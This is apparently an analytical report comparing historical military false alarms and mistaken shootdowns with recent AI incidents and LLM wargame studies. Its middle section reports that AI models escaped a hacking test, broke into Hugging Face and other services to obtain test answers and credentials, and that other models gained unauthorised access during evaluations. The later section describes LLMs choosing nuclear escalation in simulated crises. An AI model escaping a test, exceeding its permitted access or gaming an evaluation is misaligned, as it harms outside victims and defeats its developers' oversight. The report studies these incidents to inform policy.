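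Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated for the Armed Services Committee and found, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), that officers had three reasons to disbelieve the display. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. It still took about half an hour to close the incident. On 6 June, a software patch meant to catch a repeat failed to do so, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

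Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, concluded that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". Both conclusions could be right, since most crises stop well short of war. The GAO also blamed the 1980 alarms partly on software that did not check outgoing messages properly. Engineers could have foreseen that problem, and NORAD later added checks and stopped using the attack format for routine tests.

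### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

The Soviet alarm came at a much worse time. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that in 1983 some senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike. Three weeks before the alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a satellite system that had been in service for less than a year reported five missile launches from the United States. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensors.

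Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The visual image did not confirm any launch, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), a research site, adds that the system's designers were especially proud that computers, not people, assessed the data, so it took courage to insist that the computer was wrong.

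Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks it very unlikely that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, although popular accounts say he did. The alarm had probably gone up the chain of command automatically, and there were several command centres between Petrov and anybody who could act on it. At most, the leadership would then have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but was not itself a launch order. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching.

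This is the best-informed account available, but it relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because almost no Soviet documents about such accidents have come to light. It also describes what the procedures required, which frightened leaders might not have followed. The public learned of the incident only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Aircraft shot down by mistake

The American and Soviet false alarms ended without an attack, but on 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was climbing out of Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral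 William Fogarty, found that the equipment had worked as designed and that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role in the mistake. An operator had probably picked up a military signal from another aircraft and attributed it to the airliner.

The captain had less than four minutes to decide after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight. The ship also sent radio warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Iran called the attack deliberate, and the Pentagon hurt its own credibility by first announcing that it had shot down an F-14. Yet Iran did not escalate. Two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq, and some historians think its leaders did so partly because they mistook the shootdown for a sign that the United States was entering the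 war against them.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery misidentified a returning British Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar and shot it down, killing both crew. On 2 April the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles killed its pilot. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide and lacked full communications with other units, and that their training had emphasised fast reactions and trust in the system. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably also failed.

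The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a very low rate of misclassification would produce more false targets than real ones. The Patriot system's largely automatic mode suited a heavy missile attack, which never came. Because the victims were allies, the British government assumed from the start that the shootdown was a mistake. But on 24 March, after an American F-16's instruments warned that a radar had locked on, its pilot fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery and damaged its radar.

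The most recent of these shootdowns happened on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack but left its civilian airspace open. An air defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Flight 752, which had just taken off, and killed all 176 people on board. Iran's accident investigators reported that the unit had not realigned its radar after moving, so the directions it showed were off by more than 100 degrees and a departing airliner seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried but failed to reach the command centre, and fired without permission. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

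Iran denied responsibility for three days. A Canadian government team later found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible and considered their explanation incomplete. The incident did not restart the exchange of strikes with the United States, which had already decided against further attacks because the Iranian missiles had killed no Americans.

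### Missiles that crossed a border

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace, carried no warhead and killed nobody. India first attributed the launch to a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, but an air force inquiry blamed three officers for not following procedure, and the government dismissed them. The air force later told a court that the crew had moved the missiles with their combat connectors still plugged in.

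India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and their militaries share a hotline, but Pakistani officials complained that India did not use it. India acknowledged the launch two days later, after Pakistan had already announced it. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to retaliate but held back because something about the flight seemed amiss. Well before India explained the launch, Pakistan had seen a single missile come down without exploding, when no crisis was under way.

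On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, while Russia was bombarding Ukraine. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. President Zelensky blamed Russia. The Associated Press reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, citing an unnamed American intelligence official, but later withdrew the story. Poland raised the readiness of some units and considered requesting formal NATO consultations.

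President Biden said within hours that the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. By the next day Poland and NATO had concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile, although Ukraine disputed this. The allies could wait for evidence because their radar had been monitoring the area and they were in constant contact with each other. But General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, said that staff had tried and failed to reach his Russian counterpart.

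### What stopped them

| Episode | What failed | Time available | What the other state believed | What helped or hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data entered the live display | Minutes | Moscow learned later and protested | Sensors contradicted the display |
| NORAD, 1980 | Chip corrupted routine messages | Minutes | Unclear whether Moscow saw the alert | Displays were inconsistent |
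| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Minutes | Washington was not involved | Petrov's doubts and a delayed-launch policy |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Crew misread correct data | Under 4 minutes | Iran called it deliberate | Fighting at sea encouraged the error |
| Patriot, 2003 | Software misclassified aircraft | About 1 minute in the Tornado case | Britain accepted it as an error | Crews had learned to trust the system |
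| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Misaligned radar | 10 seconds, by Iran's account | Ukraine and Canada suspected a missile | Call to command failed |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Crew left launch connectors plugged in | Under 4 minutes over Pakistan | Pakistan was suspicious and wanted a joint inquiry | No warhead, no crisis, a slow admission |
| Przewodów, 2022 | Air defence missile went astray | About a day | Poland first suspected Russia | Allied radar and consultation |

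Doubting the machine seems to have helped when officers had another source of data and a few minutes to look at it. Petrov had the visual image, and the American officers had their raw sensor readings. Somebody also voiced doubt on the *Vincennes*, but that did not prevent the attack. The Iranian missile operator had only one radar, which was misleading, and a call that the operator tried to make did not go through.

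Communication within one side was often decisive. For example, Strategic Air Command could phone NORAD to check. Communication between adversaries did not stop any of the eight episodes, either because nobody used the channel in time or because the call failed. Similarly, a Russian radar system raised an alarm in January 1995 over a large Norwegian research rocket. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. These cases don't show that channels between adversaries work, though such channels may still be worth having.

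In all three cases where crews fired at aircraft by mistake, a wider conflict was under way, and the crews were expecting an attack and had between seconds and a few minutes to decide. This suggests that people are a much weaker safeguard in combat than they were at NORAD. It doesn't prove that pressure caused the errors, because these cases were listed because somebody fired, and nobody has counted the airliners that frightened crews didn't fire at.

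### Robust restraint or good luck

Those who think restraint is robust can point to how many warnings were filtered out. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. In 1979 and 1980, only four incidents reached the next level, which brought in senior commanders, and none reached the last, which would have brought in the president. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent an automatic alert order to about thirty Soviet missile command centres, only one of which obeyed. He also writes that in 1978 the commander of a radar site, while showing off its computer to a visiting party official, accidentally told the General Staff that China had launched a missile attack. A higher command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody started the retaliation procedure.

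Wright thinks circumstances mattered more. Relations were fairly calm in November 1979 but deteriorated within weeks, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Communications might also have failed, or the radars might have picked up unrelated launches. The last possibility is plausible. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. Sagan argued that such a coincidence, or a serious political crisis, could have made officials jumpier.

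Calm alone can't explain the outcomes, because 1983 was a very tense year. But neither superpower is known to have faced a large, realistic false attack at the height of a crisis. The false attack in November 1979 was large and realistic but came at a calmer time, the one in June 1980 made no sense, and the one in 1983 was small. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles in 1983 if the satellite had reported hundreds of launches. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure is a good reason to doubt that. It would be less reassuring today, because Russia's nuclear doctrine since 2020 has explicitly mentioned using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data that missiles are on their way.

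The mistaken attacks support a more limited optimism. After each attack, governments had days to decide how to respond, and none started a new war over it. There is therefore better evidence of restraint by governments with time to investigate than by crews with a minute to decide whether to fire. The governments also had an interest in avoiding war, which fits the sceptics' view that accidents don't cause wars unless leaders want war.

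### Why near misses are hard to count

The record is incomplete, partly because officials wanted it that way. In June 1980 Brown promised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" but to make repairs "with a minimum of publicity". The public did not learn of a brief false alarm on 28 May 1980 until 2012. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data caused by faulty equipment, which its spokesmen guessed occurred two or three times a year. In 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring despite the repairs.

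Retelling distorts the record too, because a story about one man saving the world spreads more widely than one about several layers of command. In one of the best-known anecdotes, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, is waiting at three in the morning to tell the president that 2,200 missiles are coming. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

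Better records would not solve the larger problem, which is that the sample contains no nuclear wars. Suppose there were ten serious false alarms during the Cold War, each with a 4% chance of causing a nuclear war. The chance of avoiding one would have been about 66%. If there were instead a hundred alarms, each with a 0.4% chance, it would have been about 67%. Peace is about equally likely in both cases, so we can learn very little about the total danger from the number of near misses alone.

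As with the Cold War's proxy wars, the peaceful outcome also can't show whether the risk was serious or tiny. The record is further biased because a full nuclear war might have left few historians to record it, so surviving researchers would tend to find a history without one whatever the odds had been.

Past near misses show that components fail and that operators get confused. NTI (2025), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, writes that they "demonstrate that failure is likely". Whether they also show that war is likely depends on how many safeguards remained in each case and whether those safeguards could have failed together. The best evidence on this is a detailed reconstruction like Podvig's.

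### How far the cases apply to AI

RAND has suggested that past mistaken attacks by autonomous systems may help explain failures of more advanced ones. The Patriot cases seem the most relevant, because the crews had little time to judge the software's classification and little reason to distrust it. The cases also show what can happen when a system works in conditions very different from those it was built for. An AI system that screens ordinary network traffic for attacks similarly encounters vast numbers of harmless events for each hostile one.

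Reliability may have a disadvantage, because operators get less practice at doubting a system that is right nearly every time. Its rare errors may then get further before anyone catches them. Soviet operators dismissed false alarms partly because they knew their equipment was poor.

Some of the old safeguards don't carry over well to modern AI. The faulty chip produced numbers that looked like nonsense, while a language model's mistakes are often fluent and plausible. NORAD could compare a computer's output with infrared satellites and radars, which detect different physical signs of a launch. A forged recording or an intrusion into a power grid often can't be checked in an equivalent way. Agreement between two AI systems may provide little confirmation if they come from the same model or learned from the same data.

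In all of these episodes, the equipment also belonged to armed forces, so a government could in principle question the crew, seize the records and explain what happened. Even so, India took two days to acknowledge its missile, and Iran took three to admit that it had shot down the airliner. If a civilian AI system were at fault, a private company might hold the records, possibly in another country, and the government under suspicion would first have to find out which company to ask.

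## Recorded incidents with AI systems

In July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company, found an AI agent inside its servers and disclosed the intrusion before it knew whose agent it was. Of the incidents on public record, this one comes closest to the sequence arms control researchers fear, in which an AI system attacks an outsider without orders and the victim has to guess why. In most other well-known cases, people deliberately used AI to do harm, or armed forces used it in a war already under way.

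### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent had carried out an entire intrusion into part of the company's systems. The agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that the agent had altered the public models that people download. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the agent had taken about 17,000 actions in four and a half days.

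The company did not know which model powered the agent, but thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. It had already reported the attack to the authorities. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that it went to local police. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), the interviewer refers to the FBI, and Delangue does not correct her, saying only that companies have to report such attacks.

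The disclosure of 16 July named no suspect, and there is no public evidence that Hugging Face or the American authorities blamed a foreign government before the attacker was publicly identified. Afterwards, Delangue wrote on X that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a frontier lab, one of the few companies that build the most capable models. On CBS News on 2 August, Delangue said that a cyberattack makes people think of nation states and hacker groups, not of a company like OpenAI. Both statements could be true if one describes a first reaction and the other a later guess, but Delangue made both with hindsight.

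On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol (its flagship at the time) and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. The models left the test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. A victim or investigator would have had trouble guessing this motive, because an intruder that collects credentials and copies internal data looks like a spy or a thief.

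The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that the companies' first accounts described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems. Accounts also differ on who noticed first. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity, but accepts that Hugging Face had already begun containing it when the two teams made contact. According to Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI. If those sources are right, OpenAI could not have admitted the error any earlier because it did not know about it.

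On 28 July, a week after its admission, OpenAI added that the models had also used publicly visible credentials to get into four accounts on four other online services. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI had also found a few more accounts that its models had entered during other tests. Two days later, Hugging Face corrected its description of which outsiders were involved. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that an unknown third party had set up one of the outside systems that the models used.

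Hugging Face quickly accepted OpenAI's explanation. After about a day of working with OpenAI's staff, Delangue wrote that there had been no malicious intent. The explanation was easier to accept because Hugging Face could check what OpenAI's engineers said against its own log of the agent's actions. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. This is roughly the kind of checkable admission that would calm a suspicious government. But the two companies were in the same country and on good terms. A victim in China might have waited much longer for OpenAI to call and been less willing to believe its explanation.

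Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, a problem few people had foreseen. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which it could run on its own machines. With AI's help, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Restrictions meant to prevent misuse can therefore slow down attribution. They did little harm in this case because Hugging Face had an alternative, but a hospital or a ministry might not have one.

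### How governments reacted

Both companies are American. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* places OpenAI in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York. OpenAI's update did not name the four other services. China's only known connection to the incident was that the model that helped the victim was made there. No government therefore had to decide whether another state had attacked it, and the reactions were about regulating companies.

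In Washington, representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act within days. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, it would require developers of models that cost $100 million or more to train to keep the ability to throttle or shut them down. On 31 July the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they complain that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". The White House was less keen on new rules. In CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), the director, Sean Cairncross, says regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours.

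OpenAI may have had no legal duty in the United States to tell anyone about the breach, because it fell far below the thresholds in California's and New York's laws on reporting AI incidents. Booth explains that these laws apply only where an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

European officials were annoyed at how they found out. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, told The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for such models only on 2 August, and its unit for evaluating the most advanced ones had 36 staff. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI then informed EU officials, as did Anthropic, which had had its own incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office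 Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report from 14 October, states that the office found the companies' information insufficient and demanded more.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU's AI Act applies to models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but is not entirely clear about how serious they must be. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that OpenAI's breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems.

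Chinese state media mostly treated the incident as good publicity. In the Global Times article *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, Chen, Tao and Chen (2026) quote experts who see GLM-5.2's role as proof of the value of open development and international cooperation. The Next Web contrasts Washington's reaction with a speech on AI governance that Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai that month, but Xi spoke before OpenAI's admission.

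Several experts in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) call for more dialogue between the United States and China. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who took part in cyber discussions with China for more than a decade, is doubtful. In an interview with Hendrix for *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (2026), Nguyen says that trust is very low and that only a much more damaging incident than this breach would make the two governments negotiate seriously.

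### Other tests that reached real networks

In the same summer as the Hugging Face breach, tests at Irregular, a security firm that AI companies hire to measure how well their models can hack, also reached real networks. OpenAI described its incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from that breach. CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'* discusses three more incidents that Anthropic disclosed, in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during evaluations of their hacking skills.

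In each incident, a company had a model practise attacks, and some of the attacks hit real targets. The developers and evaluators worked out what had happened and disclosed it, and no government publicly blamed another. But using an outside evaluator makes attribution harder, because a victim may trace the traffic to the evaluator without knowing which company made the model. Irregular, for example, is an evaluator with Israeli founders. If one of its tests had accidentally reached an Iranian network in the summer of 2026, a few months after Israel and the United States had gone to war with Iran, Iranian officials would surely have suspected a deliberate attack before a configuration error.

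An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of test environments before, and that the company always tried to fix the vulnerabilities. OpenAI had revealed one such case the day before it admitted the breach. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. A researcher who was having lunch in a park found out when an email arrived from the model.

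Some people suspect that companies exaggerate these incidents. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares, benefits when investors hear how powerful its models are. Others objected that OpenAI's wording shifted the blame from its managers to its models. Both complaints are fair, and people had chosen to switch safeguards off. But Hugging Face had recorded and reported the breach before OpenAI said anything about it, so the evidence doesn't depend on OpenAI's account.

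### State-linked hacking with commercial models

The record of deliberate misuse is longer. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese hacking group had used its Claude models for nine months against targets in Vietnam and had apparently compromised telecommunications companies and government databases. The same report described North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at American companies, earning money for their sanctioned government.

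In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September. The attackers got into a small number of the organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only at a few decision points. Claude also made things up, such as credentials that did not work, so the operators still had to check its results. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

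The company could attribute the operation because it could see the attackers' accounts and their instructions to the model, which none of the victims could. But the public had to trust an American company's word about a Chinese operation, and security researchers complained that the report contained almost none of the technical traces they needed to check it. The Chinese government routinely denies such charges.

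The response was mild by the standards of international disputes, with no visible retaliation. Anthropic closed the accounts, notified victims and informed the authorities, and a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. States all practise espionage and usually respond to it mildly. So far, AI has changed how much labour espionage takes more than how governments respond to it.

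In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malicious software in emails to government bodies. The software got its commands by querying Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face's servers. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. An investigator who looked only at the model would have found a Chinese product on an American platform, but the context made Russia the obvious suspect. Because Russia and Ukraine were already at war, the discovery added very little to the tension between them. In February 2026 Google reported that government-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were all using AI in their operations.

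To get Claude's help, the attackers in Anthropic's November case pretended to work for a legitimate security company that was testing its clients' defences. The Hugging Face breach, ten months after that operation, was a genuine test that looked like a hostile operation. A government that hears "it was only a test" from a rival therefore has one real example of the claim being false and one of it being true, and has good reason to ask for the logs.

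### Forged recordings and invented battles

A forged recording about rigging Slovakia's election appeared two days before the vote on 30 September 2023, when the law restricted campaigning and media coverage, so there was little time to rebut it. The supposed speakers, Michal Šimečka of the Progressive Slovakia party and the journalist Monika Tódová, denied having the conversation, and fact-checkers found signs of manipulation. Šimečka's party finished second to Robert Fico's.

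Within weeks of the election, Fico's government stopped sending Ukraine weapons from the army's stocks, so the result mattered to the war there. But the clip probably did not decide the election, so it is not a strong example of AI misuse affecting international security. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (de Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) argues that the clip alone cannot explain the outcome, and points to low public trust and to Slovak politicians who were already spreading pro-Russian stories. No one attributed the clip firmly enough to support a diplomatic response. The foreign ministry did summon a Russian diplomat after the vote, but only because Russia's foreign intelligence chief had accused the United States of meddling in the election.

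In May 2025, forgeries circulated while India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, were exchanging strikes. In one video altered with AI, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. The video drew hundreds of thousands of views, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Much of the other false material did not involve AI. People reposted old footage and passed off video game scenes as combat, and Indian television channels reported a naval attack on Karachi that had not happened.

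When users asked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, about a circulating video, it misidentified old footage of the airport in Khartoum, Sudan, as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan air base. The error required no forgery, and it was believable because India did strike Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of Pakistan's army.

Neither government is known to have based a military decision on the false material, and both armies had their own radar and casualty reports. A ceasefire took hold on 10 May, three days after the strikes began. The false material may still have made compromise less popular in both countries, but nobody has measured that effect, and both publics were already angry.

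Fabricated footage of missile strikes and burning cities spread again when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Much of it came from people who wanted clicks. X, which shares advertising income with popular accounts, announced in March that it would suspend these payments for 90 days to anyone who posted AI-made war videos without a label. A forgery that looks like enemy propaganda may therefore have been made only to earn advertising income. The fakes did not cause the war, and there is no public evidence that they changed its course.

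### Civilian drones in Ukraine

In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Chinese drone maker DJI suspended its business in both countries so that nobody would use its drones in combat. Both armies kept getting the drones through volunteers and through resellers in other countries, and used them to direct artillery and drop grenades.

DJI also faced an accusation of taking sides in the war in Ukraine. The company sold a device that let police and airports locate its drones and their pilots to keep civilian airspace safe. In March 2022, Ukraine's minister for digital affairs, Mykhailo Fedorov, complained that Russian forces were using it to find and kill Ukrainians. DJI denied helping Russia.

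States reacted with trade measures. The Pentagon added DJI to its list of Chinese military companies in October 2022, a designation the company disputes, and China restricted exports of some drones the following year. Neither Russia nor Ukraine treated the drones as an attack by China. The case supports the claim that civilian products change wars, but it is weaker evidence about AI because people steered most of these drones by hand.

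### The school in Minab

The deadliest of these incidents happened in the Iran war. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets. One strike hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

The cause is still uncertain. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) summarises press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

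These explanations are not mutually exclusive. If the target list was out of date, the software may have processed it correctly and the strike would still have hit the school. Armed forces made that kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999, American forces relying on faulty maps bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. AI may have increased the pace. A thousand targets in a day is one every minute and a half, too fast for anyone to examine each closely if they were reviewed one at a time. But many people work on targets in parallel, and some had presumably prepared the list well before the war. Only the Pentagon's records could show how long anyone spent on the school.

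Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes. He apparently did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one, and the public can't tell whether it had anything to do with the target. A developer that doesn't know whether its model contributed to an error cannot learn much from it, let alone explain it to a foreign government.

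Iran could tell relatively easily who had attacked it, because only the two countries it was at war with were bombing it. It was harder to tell whether the attackers had meant to hit a school, and months of official silence left that question open. No one can say whether the strike escalated the war, because it was one of more than a thousand that day.

### How far the feared sequence has gone

The first steps of the sequence, which a sceptic could have dismissed as speculation before 2026, have now happened. AI systems have broken into outsiders' networks without anyone ordering them to. In the Hugging Face case, the victim did not at first know who was responsible, and the developer, if Reuters' sources are right, did not know that anything had happened.

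None of the cases reached the later steps. When models acted without orders, no government saw the act as a rival's attack. The cases that set states against each other involved deliberate hacking, deliberate forgery or an existing war. Nobody has yet seen how a government responds when a rival country's AI system breaks into something important during a crisis and the rival says it was an accident.

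Governments have had too few chances to respond for this to be evidence that they respond calmly. The number of incidents is also uncertain. The public knows about the test escapes largely because companies chose to disclose them, which the American reporting laws would not have required. Attacks that a victim noticed but never traced may be recorded in police files as the work of unknown criminals. Governments may also have settled some incidents in private, and those would be the most informative because they would show whether officials believed each other.

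Publicity also distorts the record in the other direction. Journalists write about the agent that broke into a company but not the thousands of tests in which no agent escaped, so even a complete list of incidents would not show how often tests lead to them. To estimate how often such an error leads to a clash between states, researchers would need to know how many tests companies run, how many reach a foreign network, and how often the victim's government suspects a rival. The companies could supply the first two figures. The third depends on a situation that has not yet occurred in public, so researchers have had to use hypothetical scenarios.

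## Simulations: language models making decisions in invented crises

A crisis game, or wargame, is an exercise in which players make decisions in an invented crisis. Armed forces have long run such games with officers and officials as players. In the past few years, researchers have also run them with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A model can play the same crisis many times and write a reason for every move.

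In most of these games, some models threaten or use nuclear weapons far more readily than governments have since 1945. A change in a game's design can make a cautious model look reckless, so this result is less informative than it sounds. The games are better evidence of how consistent a model's advice is and how models behave after an accident.

### The first studies

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation had a colour for a name and goals loosely based on those of a real country, and the same model ran all eight in each simulation. Every day, each nation could send any number of messages and pick up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade deals to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the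 models that their actions would have real-world consequences, and did not mention a simulation. Five models each played ten times from each of three starting points: a quiet day, an invasion and a cyberattack.

To measure escalation, the researchers gave each action a score: −2 for a conciliatory step such as disarming, 0 for business as usual, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. On this scale, it takes 30 conciliatory steps to offset one nuclear strike.

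From the quiet start, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. No model de-escalated significantly over the two weeks from any starting point, and all of them built up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." OpenAI did not offer that version as an ordinary product, but people can often remove the safety training from other models.

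Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think such findings caused too much alarm. They reran the quiet start with a small model, Mistral 7B, and made changes that any user could make. Removing nearly all the randomness from the model's choice of words cut its average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only about 8%. But if a sentence or two can halve a model's escalation score, other sentences could presumably raise it, and an official in a hurry may not notice that their wording has this effect.

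*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and language models played a wargame that included an AI accident. The 214 human players had backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia, and were divided into 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan, and first recommended how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever the teams recommended, the president used the weapon, which misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams then planned a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game.

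Of the game's 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. But this count gives every action equal weight, and opening fire matters more than raising defence production. GPT-3.5, the closest match by this count, was also the most likely of the three to fire on Chinese vessels. It became more likely to do so when the researchers added the president's priorities to its briefing, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis.

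After the misfire, 65% of the human teams that had begun with conciliatory moves switched to aggressive ones. The figure was 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models, although the margins of error overlap.

Lamparth and colleagues described a "farcical harmony" in the models' simulated discussions, in which players hardly ever disagreed. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference. That is a serious drawback for using such models to predict how a particular leader would react to an accident. The game also tested only the side whose weapon had misfired. The researchers scripted China's response, so the results can't show how a victim would interpret the accident.

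### Payne's game and its accidents

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a King's College London game in which language models led both sides, two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

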